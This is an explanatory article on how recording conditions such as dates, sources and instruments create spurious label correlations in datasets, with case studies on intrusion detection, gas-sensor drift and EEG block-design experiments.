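# Spurious correlations between recorded metadata and target labels: how they enter datasets, and how to detect and remove them

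## How the conditions of collection come to predict the label

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. People collect each example on a particular date, with a particular instrument and from a particular source. When these conditions differ between categories, a classifier can score well by recognising the conditions, and it may learn little about the things it was meant to recognise. The correlation between conditions and label is then spurious, because it results from how the dataset was put together. This problem occurs in medical imaging, genomics, network security and text classification, and it is easy to miss because the usual way of testing a model does not expose it.

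The label is the variable that a model learns to predict. Metadata are recorded facts about how, when, where, by whom or with what a data point was collected or stored, as distinct from its content. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, gives the example of a photograph, whose file also holds the date, the place and the camera settings. A collection condition may also leave a trace, a mark in the data themselves from which a model can recover the condition even without the metadata. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label in one dataset through a correlation that may not hold where people use the model.

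In laboratory sciences, a batch is a group of samples collected or processed together, for instance on one day, chip or machine. Laboratories work in batches because instruments, reagents and staff are limited. *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* explains that the reagent lot, operator, temperature and humidity may all change between batches.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory measures 100 samples of class A and 100 of class B over two days.

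| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 90 | 10 |
| Class B | 10 | 90 |

A rule that answers "A" for Monday and "B" for Tuesday gets 180 of the 200 samples right, an accuracy of 90%.

Two other measures can be computed from the same table. One is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If A is the positive class and Monday gets the higher score, the probability that a random A comes from Monday and a random B from Tuesday is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that both come from the same day, and so tie, is 0.18. Since ties count half, the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

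Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical variables, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here n is the number of samples, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns. The statistic χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all cells, where "expected" is the count expected if day and class were unrelated. In this table every expected count is 50 and every observed count differs from it by 40, so χ² = 4 × 1600 / 50 = 128, and V = √(128 / 200) = 0.8.

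Testing the model on a random held-out part of the data, the standard safeguard in machine learning, does not help here. A random fifth of these samples will contain, on average, 18 As from Monday, 18 Bs from Tuesday and four exceptions, so the rule still scores about 90%. The same rule would score 50% if the laboratory had measured 50 samples of each class on each day, and 10% if it had swapped the days.

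### Two conditions for harm

Such a correlation can mislead a model only if the metadata predict the label in the dataset and the model has some way of reading the metadata. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call the first property utility and the second detectability. In the example, if a model can recover the day from the measurements only 80% of the time, regardless of class, its accuracy through this shortcut is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If it can only guess the day, the shortcut doesn't help it predict the label.

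Drenkow and colleagues measured how useful metadata is for predicting the label (utility) and how easily it can be read from the image (detectability), using scales based on mutual information. They studied ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images with diagnoses. The year of collection had the highest utility for telling malignant from benign lesions (0.052) and high detectability (0.862). Image height and width were close behind, even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test. They suggest that year and size stand in for the camera or the clinic. The patient's age had some utility (0.035) but was hard to read from the image (0.112). Skin colour was easier to read (0.424) but had no utility. To test how much utilities of this size could reduce performance, the team added an artificial, fully visible mark with the same strength of association,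 then reversed the association at test time. The AUC fell by about 0.2. They designed this test as a worst case, and a correlation would rarely reverse so completely in a real deployment.

Metadata enters a model most directly as an input column. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) examined ten public datasets for intrusion detection, the task of telling attacks from ordinary network traffic. Each connection has a destination port, a number that indicates the intended service (80 for web pages, say). Researchers usually delete the network addresses before training, since these would reveal which machines the experimenters had set up as attackers, but many keep the port. D'hooge and colleagues deleted everything except the port and the label, balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%, and trained a random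 forest, which is a vote among decision trees. Most of these metadata-only baselines were between 70 and 100% accurate. On the whole of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset, accuracy was 91.8%.

The port predicted the label because of how the traffic was generated. The simulated users mostly browsed the web and used a few other services, so benign traffic went to a handful of ports, while a port scan tries a great many. The port was much less predictive when benign and malicious traffic used the same ports. In two sets of "infiltration" attacks, both kinds of traffic used the five most common ports at about equal rates, and accuracy dropped to 55% and 64%.

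A single-column test shows that a shortcut is available, but not how heavily a model with eighty columns would rely on it. D'hooge and colleagues expect any model with access to the port to learn the relation. One of their results shows how fragile the relation is. In the older NSL-KDD dataset, a "service" column that carries the same information scored 90% on a random split but 75% on the official test set, where the attacks seem to have targeted other services.

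Deleting the metadata column does not stop a model from inferring the conditions of collection from traces in the signal. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, to see whether a simple classifier could use those numbers to tell how a picture was taken or processed. When testing for camera properties, the researchers masked 95% of each image so that its subject would not reveal the answer. With every encoder trained on image–caption pairs, the classifier identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. That signal is weak, but traces of processing were much stronger. With such encoders, accuracy could exceed 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing.

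*Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), tests something close to the Monday and Tuesday example on a large scale. The team recompressed the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 22 JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied the share of images that received their class's setting, while the rest received a random one. As that share rose, the trained networks became better at predicting the compression setting. Strong correlations made them clearly worse at recognising objects in the original test images, but their accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same pattern as the training set. Weak correlations did not noticeably harm accuracy, and the natural correlations between JPEG settings and labels are weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 in the untouched ImageNet and 0.067 in its larger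 version.

### Four origins of the correlation

Collection conditions can predict the label when different classes are recorded in separate sessions. In a classic story, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) tells as a legend, a military project trained a model to recognise tanks. The photographs with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned the colour of the sky. Better-documented cases come from laboratories, where the reason is usually convenience or a lack of equipment. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* describes centres that measured gene activity on chips. One of the machines could take only four samples at a time. One centre ran two types of sample on the first day and two other types on the second, so day and sample type were confounded, and nobody could cleanly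 separate their effects afterwards. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes clinical studies in which batch and biology coincided perfectly. The classifiers reached high accuracy, and researchers eventually abandoned the datasets as useless.

**Different sources.** It is often easiest to collect each class from wherever it is plentiful. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular corpus for detecting fake news. Its 21,417 genuine articles come from one news agency, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two classes share no value in the "subject" column, so that column alone gives a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). After Verma dropped the column, stripped out the agency's name and removed duplicate articles, a simple word-counting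 classifier still scored 0.981, and it scored 0.926 even without the thousand most predictive words. The source shows in a whole house style, which deleting a short list of words will not remove.

Merging sources can have the same effect even when nobody intends to compare them. In the KDD Cup 2008, a competition to detect breast cancer from mammograms, the winning team noticed that patient numbers predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had a malignancy, compared with 1% of the 414 patients numbered between 100,000 and 500,000 (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009, *Medical Data Mining*). The team suspected that the organisers had combined data from several places without hiding where each patient came from.

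Sometimes people treat a sample differently because they already know, or suspect, what it is. The same winning team found an example in another 2008 contest, on predicting hospital-acquired pneumonia. The organisers had to delete the pneumonia codes from the patient files, since these were the answer, and the deletions left a recognisable pattern of gaps. The team estimated that this pattern alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's complete entry scored 0.83. A more tentative example comes from dermatology, where doctors may draw on the skin around a lesion before surgery. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a classifier that rated benign moles as more dangerous when there were markings beside them, but it treats the possibility that doctors outline suspicious lesions more often as only a theoretical risk. Photographers also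 adapt to their subjects. In a large set of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land.

**Labels defined by metadata.** In the intrusion-detection datasets, the experimenters recorded when they ran each attack and from which machines, and derived the labels from those records. The time of a connection therefore nearly determines its label. D'hooge and colleagues found that time columns alone gave about 70% accuracy on one dataset and 85% or more on the others. More careful scheduling, such as mixing benign and malicious traffic throughout, could weaken this correlation, but some of it will remain as long as time windows decide the labels.

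### Neighbouring faults

Many researchers would call all of this leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined leakage as the use of information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how people collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. They found it in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their definition covers several faults that need different remedies. One that is easy to confuse with a shortcut is duplication, where the same item or a near copy is in both the training and the test data, so the model can succeed by memory.

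Verma's corpus has both faults, so their effects can be compared. Before cleaning, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered the F1 score by only 0.7 points, because the difference between the two sets of publishers remained. A dataset with no duplicates can also have every A from Monday. Splitting the data by patient or by object keeps the same item from appearing in both training and test sets, but it doesn't remove the correlation between day and label. Checks for either fault are rare in some fields. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies that classify images of waste. None had split the data by physical object, and only one had added a test set from a different day.

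A model's accuracy can drop on new data even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on detecting fake speech, separates shortcuts from ordinary domain shift, in which recording conditions change and almost any model gets worse. A shortcut can arise only if the condition was associated with the label during training. Diagnosing one requires changing the condition while keeping the relevant content the same.

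### When metadata are legitimate predictors

Metadata can also be good evidence. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other, and by that standard many useful predictors are spurious. Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Neither affects the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could predict the tide reasonably well from the brightness of the moonlight.

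For prediction, a relation must hold where people use the model. The relation between moonlight and tides will, but the one between Monday and class A will hold only if the laboratory keeps measuring A on Mondays. The information must also be available when the prediction is due, and must not presuppose the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Like Drenkow and colleagues, they leave it to people who know the field to judge which features are legitimate. That seems unavoidable, since a strong association looks the same in the dataset whether or not it will last.

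In 126 of the 287 machine-learning papers Bell and Wang analysed, researchers judged correlations by whether they generalise, but rarely said to which data. No correlation holds under every possible distribution, so researchers can judge whether one generalises only if they state where the model will be used.

Researchers who keep the destination port as a feature argue that some attacks target particular services. D'hooge and colleagues grant that this argument has some merit, but they recommend leaving the port out. They argue that the port by itself predicts nothing if dataset makers equalise benign and malicious traffic on every port, and that it inflates the results if they don't. (An equalised port might still help in combination with other columns, which a single-column test cannot examine.) Their advice looks right for datasets whose benign traffic comes largely from simulated users,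 because the port frequencies reflect the simulation. It is less compelling for a model that a company trains and runs on its own live network, where the training data at least contains the real mix of services.

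## Gas sensors: the recording date identifies the gas

In one of the most popular datasets for comparing methods of gas recognition, the recording date largely identifies the gas, although the date of a measurement has no bearing on which gas is in the air. The sensor signals also contain clear traces of the date. Vergara and colleagues published the dataset in 2013. They placed 72 sensors in a wind tunnel, released one of ten gases (ammonia, methane and toluene among them) and recorded the response. They tested each gas at six distances from the source, five sensor temperatures and three wind speeds, and repeated each combination 20 times, which makes 18,000 recordings. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas sensor arrays in open sampling settings* (2013), the work ran from December 2010 to April 2012, and the goal was to tell the ten gases apart regardless of sensor position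 or conditions.

### How the sensors work and why they drift

A metal-oxide sensor is a film of a material such as tin oxide or zinc oxide, kept hot by a small heater. Gas on the surface changes the film's conductivity, which the instrument records as a change in resistance. The film's material and temperature determine which gases it reacts to and how strongly (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and colleagues, 2015, *Dataset from chemical gas sensor array in turbulent wind tunnel*). Because a single sensor reacts to many gases, an instrument, often called an electronic nose, combines several kinds of sensor, and a classifier learns the pattern of responses that belongs to each gas.

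A sensor's readings for the same gas change over time, which is known as drift. The surface of the sensor's film reorganises as it ages, and molecules from earlier measurements bind to it, some permanently. Temperature and humidity also shift the readings. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, call ageing and contamination first-order drift, and the effects of the surroundings second-order drift. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, which followed one instrument from 2009 to 2017, found yearly and daily cycles in its resistance on top of a slower long-term change. A reading can therefore contain information about the season, the hour and the sensor's history, even in clean air.

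Drift alone only makes gases harder to recognise. It creates a shortcut when a laboratory measures different gases at different times.

### What the file names revealed

Each filename in the dataset begins with 12 digits for the recording's date and time, so 201106060617 means 6 June 2011 at 06:17. In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) plotted these times for each gas. The experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often several weeks apart. The blocks for ammonia, carbon monoxide and toluene overlapped, but the gas never alternated from one trial to the next. The experimenters had also worked through the distances, wind speeds and sensor temperatures in sequence.

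Users of the dataset had little reason to suspect this. The original paper describes a procedure repeated for each gas, location, temperature and airflow "in a random order", which readers could take to mean that the gas was chosen at random for every trial. The later description by Fonollosa and colleagues states more explicitly that the experimenters "randomly selected one of the ten" gases before each release. Jordi Fonollosa, who had worked on the original dataset, later co-authored the critique.

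### Naming a gas before its release

Each trial lasted 260 seconds. The sensors spent the first 20 seconds in clean air, and then the gas flowed for three minutes. The sensors cannot detect a gas before its release, so a classifier given only the clean-air signal should do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten gases. This classifier is in effect a metadata-only baseline.

Dennler and colleagues used the trials from one distance, one wind speed and one sensor temperature, which leaves 20 trials per gas. They cut the readings of seven sensors on a board directly downwind of the source into 0.1-second windows. For each window, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries, on a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits. In the first window, 20 seconds before the gas release, the classifier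 identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy.

The usual remedy for drift is to subtract each sensor's starting value, leaving only the change since the trial began. The team subtracted each sensor's average over the first 0.1 seconds and reran the test.

| Time in the trial | Raw signal | Starting value subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 94.3% | chance |
| 5 s | slightly higher | clearly above chance |
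| 20 s | gas released | gas released |
| 35 s | close to 100% | around 80% |
| 40 s | 100% | near 100% |

Accuracy at 0 seconds had to fall to chance because the subtraction sets every sensor to about zero at that moment. But subtraction removes only the signal's starting level, not its slope. Suppose a sensor starts at 50 kilohms on one day and rises by 0.2 kilohms per second, and on another day starts at 40 kilohms and falls by 0.1 kilohms per second. After subtraction, both recordings start at 0, but five seconds later they are at +1 and −0.5 kilohms, so a classifier can tell the two days apart again.

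The team suspects that ageing is only part of the cause, and that the sensors were also still recovering from earlier exposures. The experimenters flushed the tunnel for two minutes between trials, which may not have been long enough. Since the gases came in blocks, the previous trial had usually involved the same gas, so traces of the gas about to be tested may have affected even the clean-air signal. Using those traces to identify the gas would still be a shortcut, because outside the laboratory a sensor's last exposure does not predict its next one.

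The 80% accuracy at 35 seconds is weaker evidence than the above-chance accuracy between 5 and 20 seconds, because some gas could have reached the sensors by 35 seconds. The gas was released at 20 seconds, and at the mean wind speed in these trials, 0.21 metres per second, air travels the full 2.5 metres of the tunnel in about 12 seconds. Dennler and colleagues assume that the gas arrived between 30 and 40 seconds, when the pattern of readings changed, but they did not measure its arrival separately. The accuracy between 5 and 20 seconds does not depend on this assumption, because it was measured before the release.

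Testing a model on signal from before the gas arrives takes little effort and is possible with any dataset that includes a lead-in period. Like the port-only test in intrusion detection, it does not show how heavily a model relies on the shortcut. It also finds only drift that is visible in clean air, so it misses drift in how strongly a sensor reacts to gas, which appears only once the gas has arrived.

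### Three gases measured close together

Dennler and colleagues then looked for a part of the dataset that might still serve as a benchmark. They kept methanol, ethylene and butanol, which the experimenters had measured within a short period. They also left out the sensor that drifted most and switched to a board with weaker drift. On the raw signal, the classifier was about 75% accurate before the gas release, where guessing would give 33.3%, and its accuracy hardly changed when the gas arrived. After they subtracted the starting value from the signal, accuracy stayed slightly above chance until the release, then rose slowly to slightly above 60%.

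That is the result a sound experiment should give, and the team considers this subset usable as long as researchers subtract the starting value. Drift may not account for the whole fall in accuracy from 100% to 60%, because the new board stood to one side of the plume and probably received less gas, which would lower accuracy even without drift. The two effects are hard to separate in this dataset, since drift was strongest on the boards near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated. The team takes this as a sign that exposure to the gas may cause long-term drift. If so, the sensors that receive the most gas also tend to be the ones whose readings are most strongly affected by the recording date.

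### Affected studies and remaining uses

In a preprint with the same title, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) listed 17 publications that had used the dataset to test gas classification and might have overestimated their accuracy. The published version lists 18. At least one of these had reported 100% accuracy, and none described subtracting the baseline. Nobody knows how large the overestimates are, because the studies used different parts of the data and few released their code. The team also worries that near-perfect scores on this dataset may have made good methods look poor when researchers tested them on less confounded data.

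The dataset remains useful for other questions. Several studies have used it to estimate the distance to a gas source from the rapid fluctuations that turbulence causes in the plume. Dennler and colleagues regard these studies as unaffected because they don't try to identify the gas. This argument seems incomplete, because the experimenters also varied the distance in sequence, which ties distance to time. But slow drift should matter less to a method that relies on fast fluctuations. Another group has also confirmed the finding on newly recorded data, which is better evidence than Dennler and colleagues' argument.

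For future recordings, the team first recommends measuring a reference gas at short intervals. Because the reference never changes, any change in the response must come from the sensor or its surroundings, so researchers can track the drift directly. The team also recommends a pseudo-random order for the gases and for every other setting. Where that is impractical, they advise recording each combination in several batches at different times, then training on some batches and testing on others. (The wind-tunnel data rarely allow this, because if a gas has only one block, holding out that block removes the gas from training.) Lastly, they recommend recording temperature, humidity and the exact time. They praise Vergara and colleagues for publishing raw signals with timestamps, since many groups share only derived features, which would have hidden the problem.

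### The dispute over a neuromorphic circuit

In one of the listed publications, Imam and Cleland (2020) described a circuit modelled on the smell centre of the mammalian brain. It ran on Loihi, an Intel chip that computes with brain-like pulses. The circuit learned one recording of each of the ten gases, consisting of a single reading from each of the 72 sensors. It then had to recognise the same recordings after the researchers replaced many of the readings with noise.

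Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023), in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, repeated the experiment with 60% of the readings replaced. The circuit recognised toluene from readings taken 90 seconds into each trial, as Imam and Cleland had reported, but it did just as well with readings taken at 15 seconds, five seconds before the gas was released. It failed when trained on one release of a gas and tested on another. With the baseline subtracted, it failed even without added noise. The team reported that a lookup table written in eight lines of code could match the circuit on the original task.

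In a published reply, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) agree that the sensors drifted and that the gases came in batches. They estimate that the changes from drift were at least as large as the differences between gases. But they consider this irrelevant to their findings, because they set out to show that the circuit can restore a learned pattern from a corrupted copy. They attribute the failure on separate releases to turbulence, which brings a different concentration to each sensor every time, and say they left out the processing stage meant to handle this.

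Their case against the lookup table, which counts exact matches and always outputs one of the known gases, is stronger. It labelled all 100 random patterns they tested as known gases, and it failed on all ten gases when they added 1 to every reading. Its accuracy on their benchmark was 8.2% when it used a different similarity measure and a threshold for rejecting unknown patterns.

The reply successfully defends the claim that the circuit restores noisy patterns, but does little to support the claim that it learned to identify odours, because the ten patterns differed at least as much by date as by gas, according to the authors' own estimate of the drift.

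### Newer recordings and benchmarks

The group behind the critique has since made its own recordings. For *High-speed odor sensing using miniaturized electronic nose* (2024), Dennler, Drix and colleagues presented odours in randomised order to an instrument that has tightly controlled sensor temperatures and can identify brief pulses of odour in less than a tenth of a second. For *Odour sensing in turbulent plumes with high-speed electronic nose* (2026), Dennler, Stark and colleagues returned to a wind tunnel and used a laser to map the gas 20 times per second while the sensors recorded. Researchers can now see when the gas reaches each sensor, which the earlier analysis had to assume. This dataset contains only acetone, so it cannot replace the old one for testing how well gases can be told apart.

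Wörner and colleagues built a dataset for studying drift, with 700 recordings from 62 sensors over 12 months. They measured all three substances on each of 39 days, so the day does not identify the substance. But they kept the same order every day, beginning with ethanol and ending with the stronger solution of 2-phenylethanol. A fixed order suits a drift study because it keeps other influences constant while the sensors age, but a classifier might use the time of day or residue from the previous sample to identify the substance. *LDAC-Net* (2026) reports accuracies between 43.4% and 59.2% for four standard networks on the raw signals, and 70.6% for its own model. Every recording includes a clean-air stage before the sample arrives, so anyone could check whether these models do better than chance on that stage alone.

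By contrast, the makers of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Twin gas sensor arrays* (2016) tested five copies of one instrument, a different copy each day, and exposed each to the same 40 combinations of gas and concentration. Day and device are confounded, but neither predicts the gas. The wind-tunnel dataset is still in use. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) evaluates its method on it, more than three years after the critique appeared.

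In medical uses of electronic noses, the label is a diagnosis, and the way clinics recruit patients can tie it to the recording date. For *Breath-Dx* (2026), Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues collected breath samples from 1,234 people in nine diagnostic groups over 13 weeks. A model could predict which of 71 recording days a sample came from with a typical error of two to three days, mainly from the sensors' baseline level. When the team kept the training and test weeks separate instead of splitting at random, AUC fell by roughly 0.05 to 0.12. For lung cancer, the best model's AUC fell from 0.812 to 0.746. Such a drop can include both the loss of a shortcut and ordinary domain shift as the sensors age, and the comparison cannot separate them.

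Tuberculosis was the extreme case, because the team recorded all of these patients in the last two weeks, at a second hospital where the only other participants were healthy. With a random split, a model could score well by recognising the hospital or the weeks. The team instead tested on the final week alone, when patients and healthy people came from the same place and time, so this shortcut would give an AUC of about 0.5. Simple logistic regression reached 0.69, and all the other methods scored between 0.47 and 0.60. Poddiakov and colleagues suggest that treatment may have made the patients' breath more normal. Models that had learned the hospital or the date would also have scored close to chance, so we cannot tell from these results which explanation is correct.

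## Brain recordings: the order of the pictures and the dispute over it

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity change within minutes, whatever the person is looking at. In 2017 a team reported that a model could tell from such recordings, with 82.9% accuracy, which of 40 classes of object a person was viewing. The team had shown all the pictures of each class in a single block, so class and time were confounded. When critics repeated the experiment with the pictures in random order, accuracy fell to chance. The original team replied that the critics' version suppresses the brain response it should measure. Both sides now agree that 82.9% was too high, but they disagree about whether the model recognised any objects.

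### One block per class

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single picture is weak compared with other signals the electrodes pick up, such as those from muscle activity and eye movements, and earlier studies had distinguished at most 12 classes of object. In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish 40, such as pandas and grand pianos, using 50 ImageNet pictures of each. Six people saw all 2,000 pictures for half a second each while 128 electrodes recorded. The 50 pictures of each class appeared consecutively in a 25-second block, with ten seconds of blank screen between blocks.

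The team trained a network on 80% of the pictures, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%. All recordings of a picture went into the same part, so no picture was in both the training and test sets, but the split did not separate recordings by time. Each block contained 50 trials, each recorded while one picture was on the screen, and all 50 had the same label. About 40 of them went into the training set and five into the test set.

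The voltage at an electrode drifts as the skin's electrical potential changes, and the person's alertness varies too. Trials recorded seconds apart therefore tend to resemble each other more than trials recorded minutes apart. Suppose that, purely because of drift, one electrode averages 12 microvolts during the block of panda pictures, 15 during the pizzas and 9 during the pianos. A model that learns these three levels will correctly label held-out trials from the same blocks but will fail if the pandas are shown at another time.

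### The same pictures in random order

Li, Johansen and colleagues tested this explanation on the original data and on new recordings in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. A first version of the paper, *Training on the test set?* (2018), reports the results for the original data. The published network scored 93.7% when they ran it themselves, and 92.9% when they gave it only one millisecond from a random moment in each trial. The response to a picture develops over several hundred milliseconds, so a single moment should contain far less information about the object than the whole trial. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%, where chance is 2.5%. This result is less informative, because brain signals differ so much between people that a model could fail on a new person even after learning real responses.

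For the new recordings, six other people watched the same 2,000 pictures, again in 40 blocks of 50. Each person saw them at least once with one class per block and once with the classes in random order. The team also used video clips of 12 activities, with similar results, for 36 recordings in all. In another test on the randomised recordings, the researchers replaced each trial's label with its block number, which contains no information about the pictures.

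*Confounds in the Data*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, lists the accuracy for each person. The table shows the range of accuracies across the six people for a support vector machine and for a convolutional network, which searches each electrode's signal for short patterns.

| Order of pictures and label | Support vector machine | Convolutional network | Convolutional network, filtered signal |
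|---|---|---|---|
| One class per block, true class | 99.9–100% | 72.3–99.5% | 37.8–70.5% |
| Random order, true class | 2.5–3.6% | 2.2–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random order, block number | 99.8–100% | 94.5–100% | 19.2–84.1% |

On the unfiltered signal, the support vector machine identified the block almost perfectly even when the block contained different objects, but it identified the objects hardly better than chance.

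The last column shows the results after a band-pass filter that kept only frequencies of 14 to 71 hertz (cycles per second), which removed slow drift in the voltage. The 2017 paper described such a filter, but its authors told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. Removing the low frequencies from the original data cut the original network's accuracy from 93% to about 30%.

Filtering weakens the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it, as the convolutional network's scores for block numbers show. Ahmed and colleagues write that filtering brought all classifiers to chance on the block recordings, but their own figures for this network contradict that. They point out elsewhere in the paper that the mix of frequencies in the signal also changes slowly. Time can therefore leave a trace even in fast rhythms.

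### Two sessions in the same order

A possible remedy is to test on a separate session. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, describes a study by another group that did this but showed the pictures in the same order both times. Li and colleagues could check whether the remedy works because they had recorded five of their six people twice in the same order. When they trained on one session and tested on the other without filtering, accuracy reached 42.3% for one person but stayed close to chance for another. With filtering, it never exceeded 5.3%.

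One of the five also did a third session, with the pictures in a different order. When the researchers paired that session with either of the others, accuracy was between 0.2 and 6.7% without filtering and between 2.1 and 2.8% with it. All three sessions used the same pictures, so familiarity with individual pictures cannot explain the higher scores for sessions in the same order. The signal seems to change in a similar way during each session, perhaps because the person tires, and a model can use this change to tell how long the session has been running. This comparison comes from only one person.

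### The original team's case

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, accept that drift inflated the original result. After filtering the same data to keep only rhythms of 55 to 95 hertz, they report an accuracy of 21.8% for the original network and 48.8% for a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet. They think such fast rhythms are unlikely to contain a lasting trace of when they were recorded, and argue that the remaining accuracy reflects real perception.

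They then used the periods when the screen was blank to test whether the signal reveals the time. If it does, a model trained on the signal recorded during the pictures should assign the ten seconds between the pandas and the pizzas to one of those two classes. Either answer counted as correct, so chance was 5%. Four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

The team also ran its own randomised experiment, with six people and 25 pictures per class, in sessions of about 11.5 minutes. No network could identify the objects. With block numbers as labels, the same four networks reached at most 11.4% accuracy. The critics' convolutional network, which had averaged 53% on the critics' filtered recordings, reached 19.6% here.

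Palazzo and colleagues blame this difference on the length of the critics' sessions. Spampinato and colleagues split the experiment into four sessions of about 4 minutes, with breaks between them, and used an eye tracker to check that people were looking at the screen. Li and colleagues recorded for 23 minutes at a time and reported neither breaks nor eye tracking. (The 4 minutes seem to exclude the blank screens, which the 23 include. Counting blank screens, each of the original sessions lasted nearly 6 minutes.) Attention can lapse after about 8 minutes of a dull task, so the critics' subjects may have stopped taking in the pictures, leaving a signal that was mostly drift.

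Random order may also weaken the brain's response. At two pictures per second with no gap, the brain is still processing a panda when the pizza appears. Someone who passively watches a mixture may also not think about what each picture shows, whereas the category is hard to miss when fifty pandas appear in a row. Palazzo and colleagues say that a fair test would leave gaps of random length between the pictures.

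Finally, the original team objects that Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each person. The team had pooled everyone's data, and expects pooling to make a model less likely to rely on drift, because drift differs from person to person.

### How well the objections hold up

Palazzo and colleagues' own figures contradict the argument about pooling. To imitate strong drift, they contaminated their data by filtering across electrodes instead of over time. On the contaminated block recordings, pooling cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 66.8% to 8.7% but raised EEG-ChannelNet's from 80.3% to 91.6%. The team also notes that EEG can identify a person with 95 to 100% accuracy. A flexible network could therefore learn a separate set of time traces for each person.

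The argument about session length is plausible but unproven. The team supports it by showing that the accuracy a model can gain from time alone is higher in longer recordings. The gain was 4.4 percentage points above chance at 4 minutes, 17.1 at 11 minutes, 50.3 at 23 minutes and 61.9 at 28 minutes. But the two shorter recordings come from the team's own laboratory and the two longer ones from the critics', so differences in equipment, staff or procedure could also explain the increase.

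The blank-screen test is a good idea, but its low scores have two possible explanations. The signal may contain little trace of time, or the change from pictures to an empty screen may alter the signal so much that a model trained on pictures can no longer detect the trace. Researchers could distinguish between the two by training a model to tell the blank periods apart, using some parts of each period for training and others for testing.

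*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* addresses most of the objection about rapid mixing with a much larger recording. One man watched 40,000 pictures in random order, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions of about six hours each. Each picture stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, which left much more time for each response to fade. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, and chance was again 2.5%. Two others reached about 5%, while EEG-ChannelNet and the original network stayed at chance. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since the best classifier already scored 7.4% with half of the recordings.

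The averaged signal showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so the man was evidently looking at the screen. But he may not have thought about what each picture showed, and each run lasted 20 minutes, though he took breaks between runs. The objection about attention is therefore weaker but not fully answered.

An experiment that keeps the blocks but breaks the link between class and time could settle most of the remaining dispute. Each class would appear in several short blocks, spread over sessions of less than eight minutes, with a new random order each time. Researchers would train on some blocks and test on others recorded at different times. People would still see several pictures of pandas in a row, so any benefit of blocks for attention or recognition would remain. If EEG-ChannelNet still scored far above 2.5%, the original team would be right that blocks bring out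 a real response. Li and colleagues came close to this design with one subject who saw the classes in two different orders, but those sessions were long. The original data cannot settle the question because each person saw each class in only one block.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the 48.8% is weak evidence that a model can recognise objects from EEG. On recordings as small as the original, every within-person test that separated class from time scored at or near chance, including the original team's own randomised experiment.

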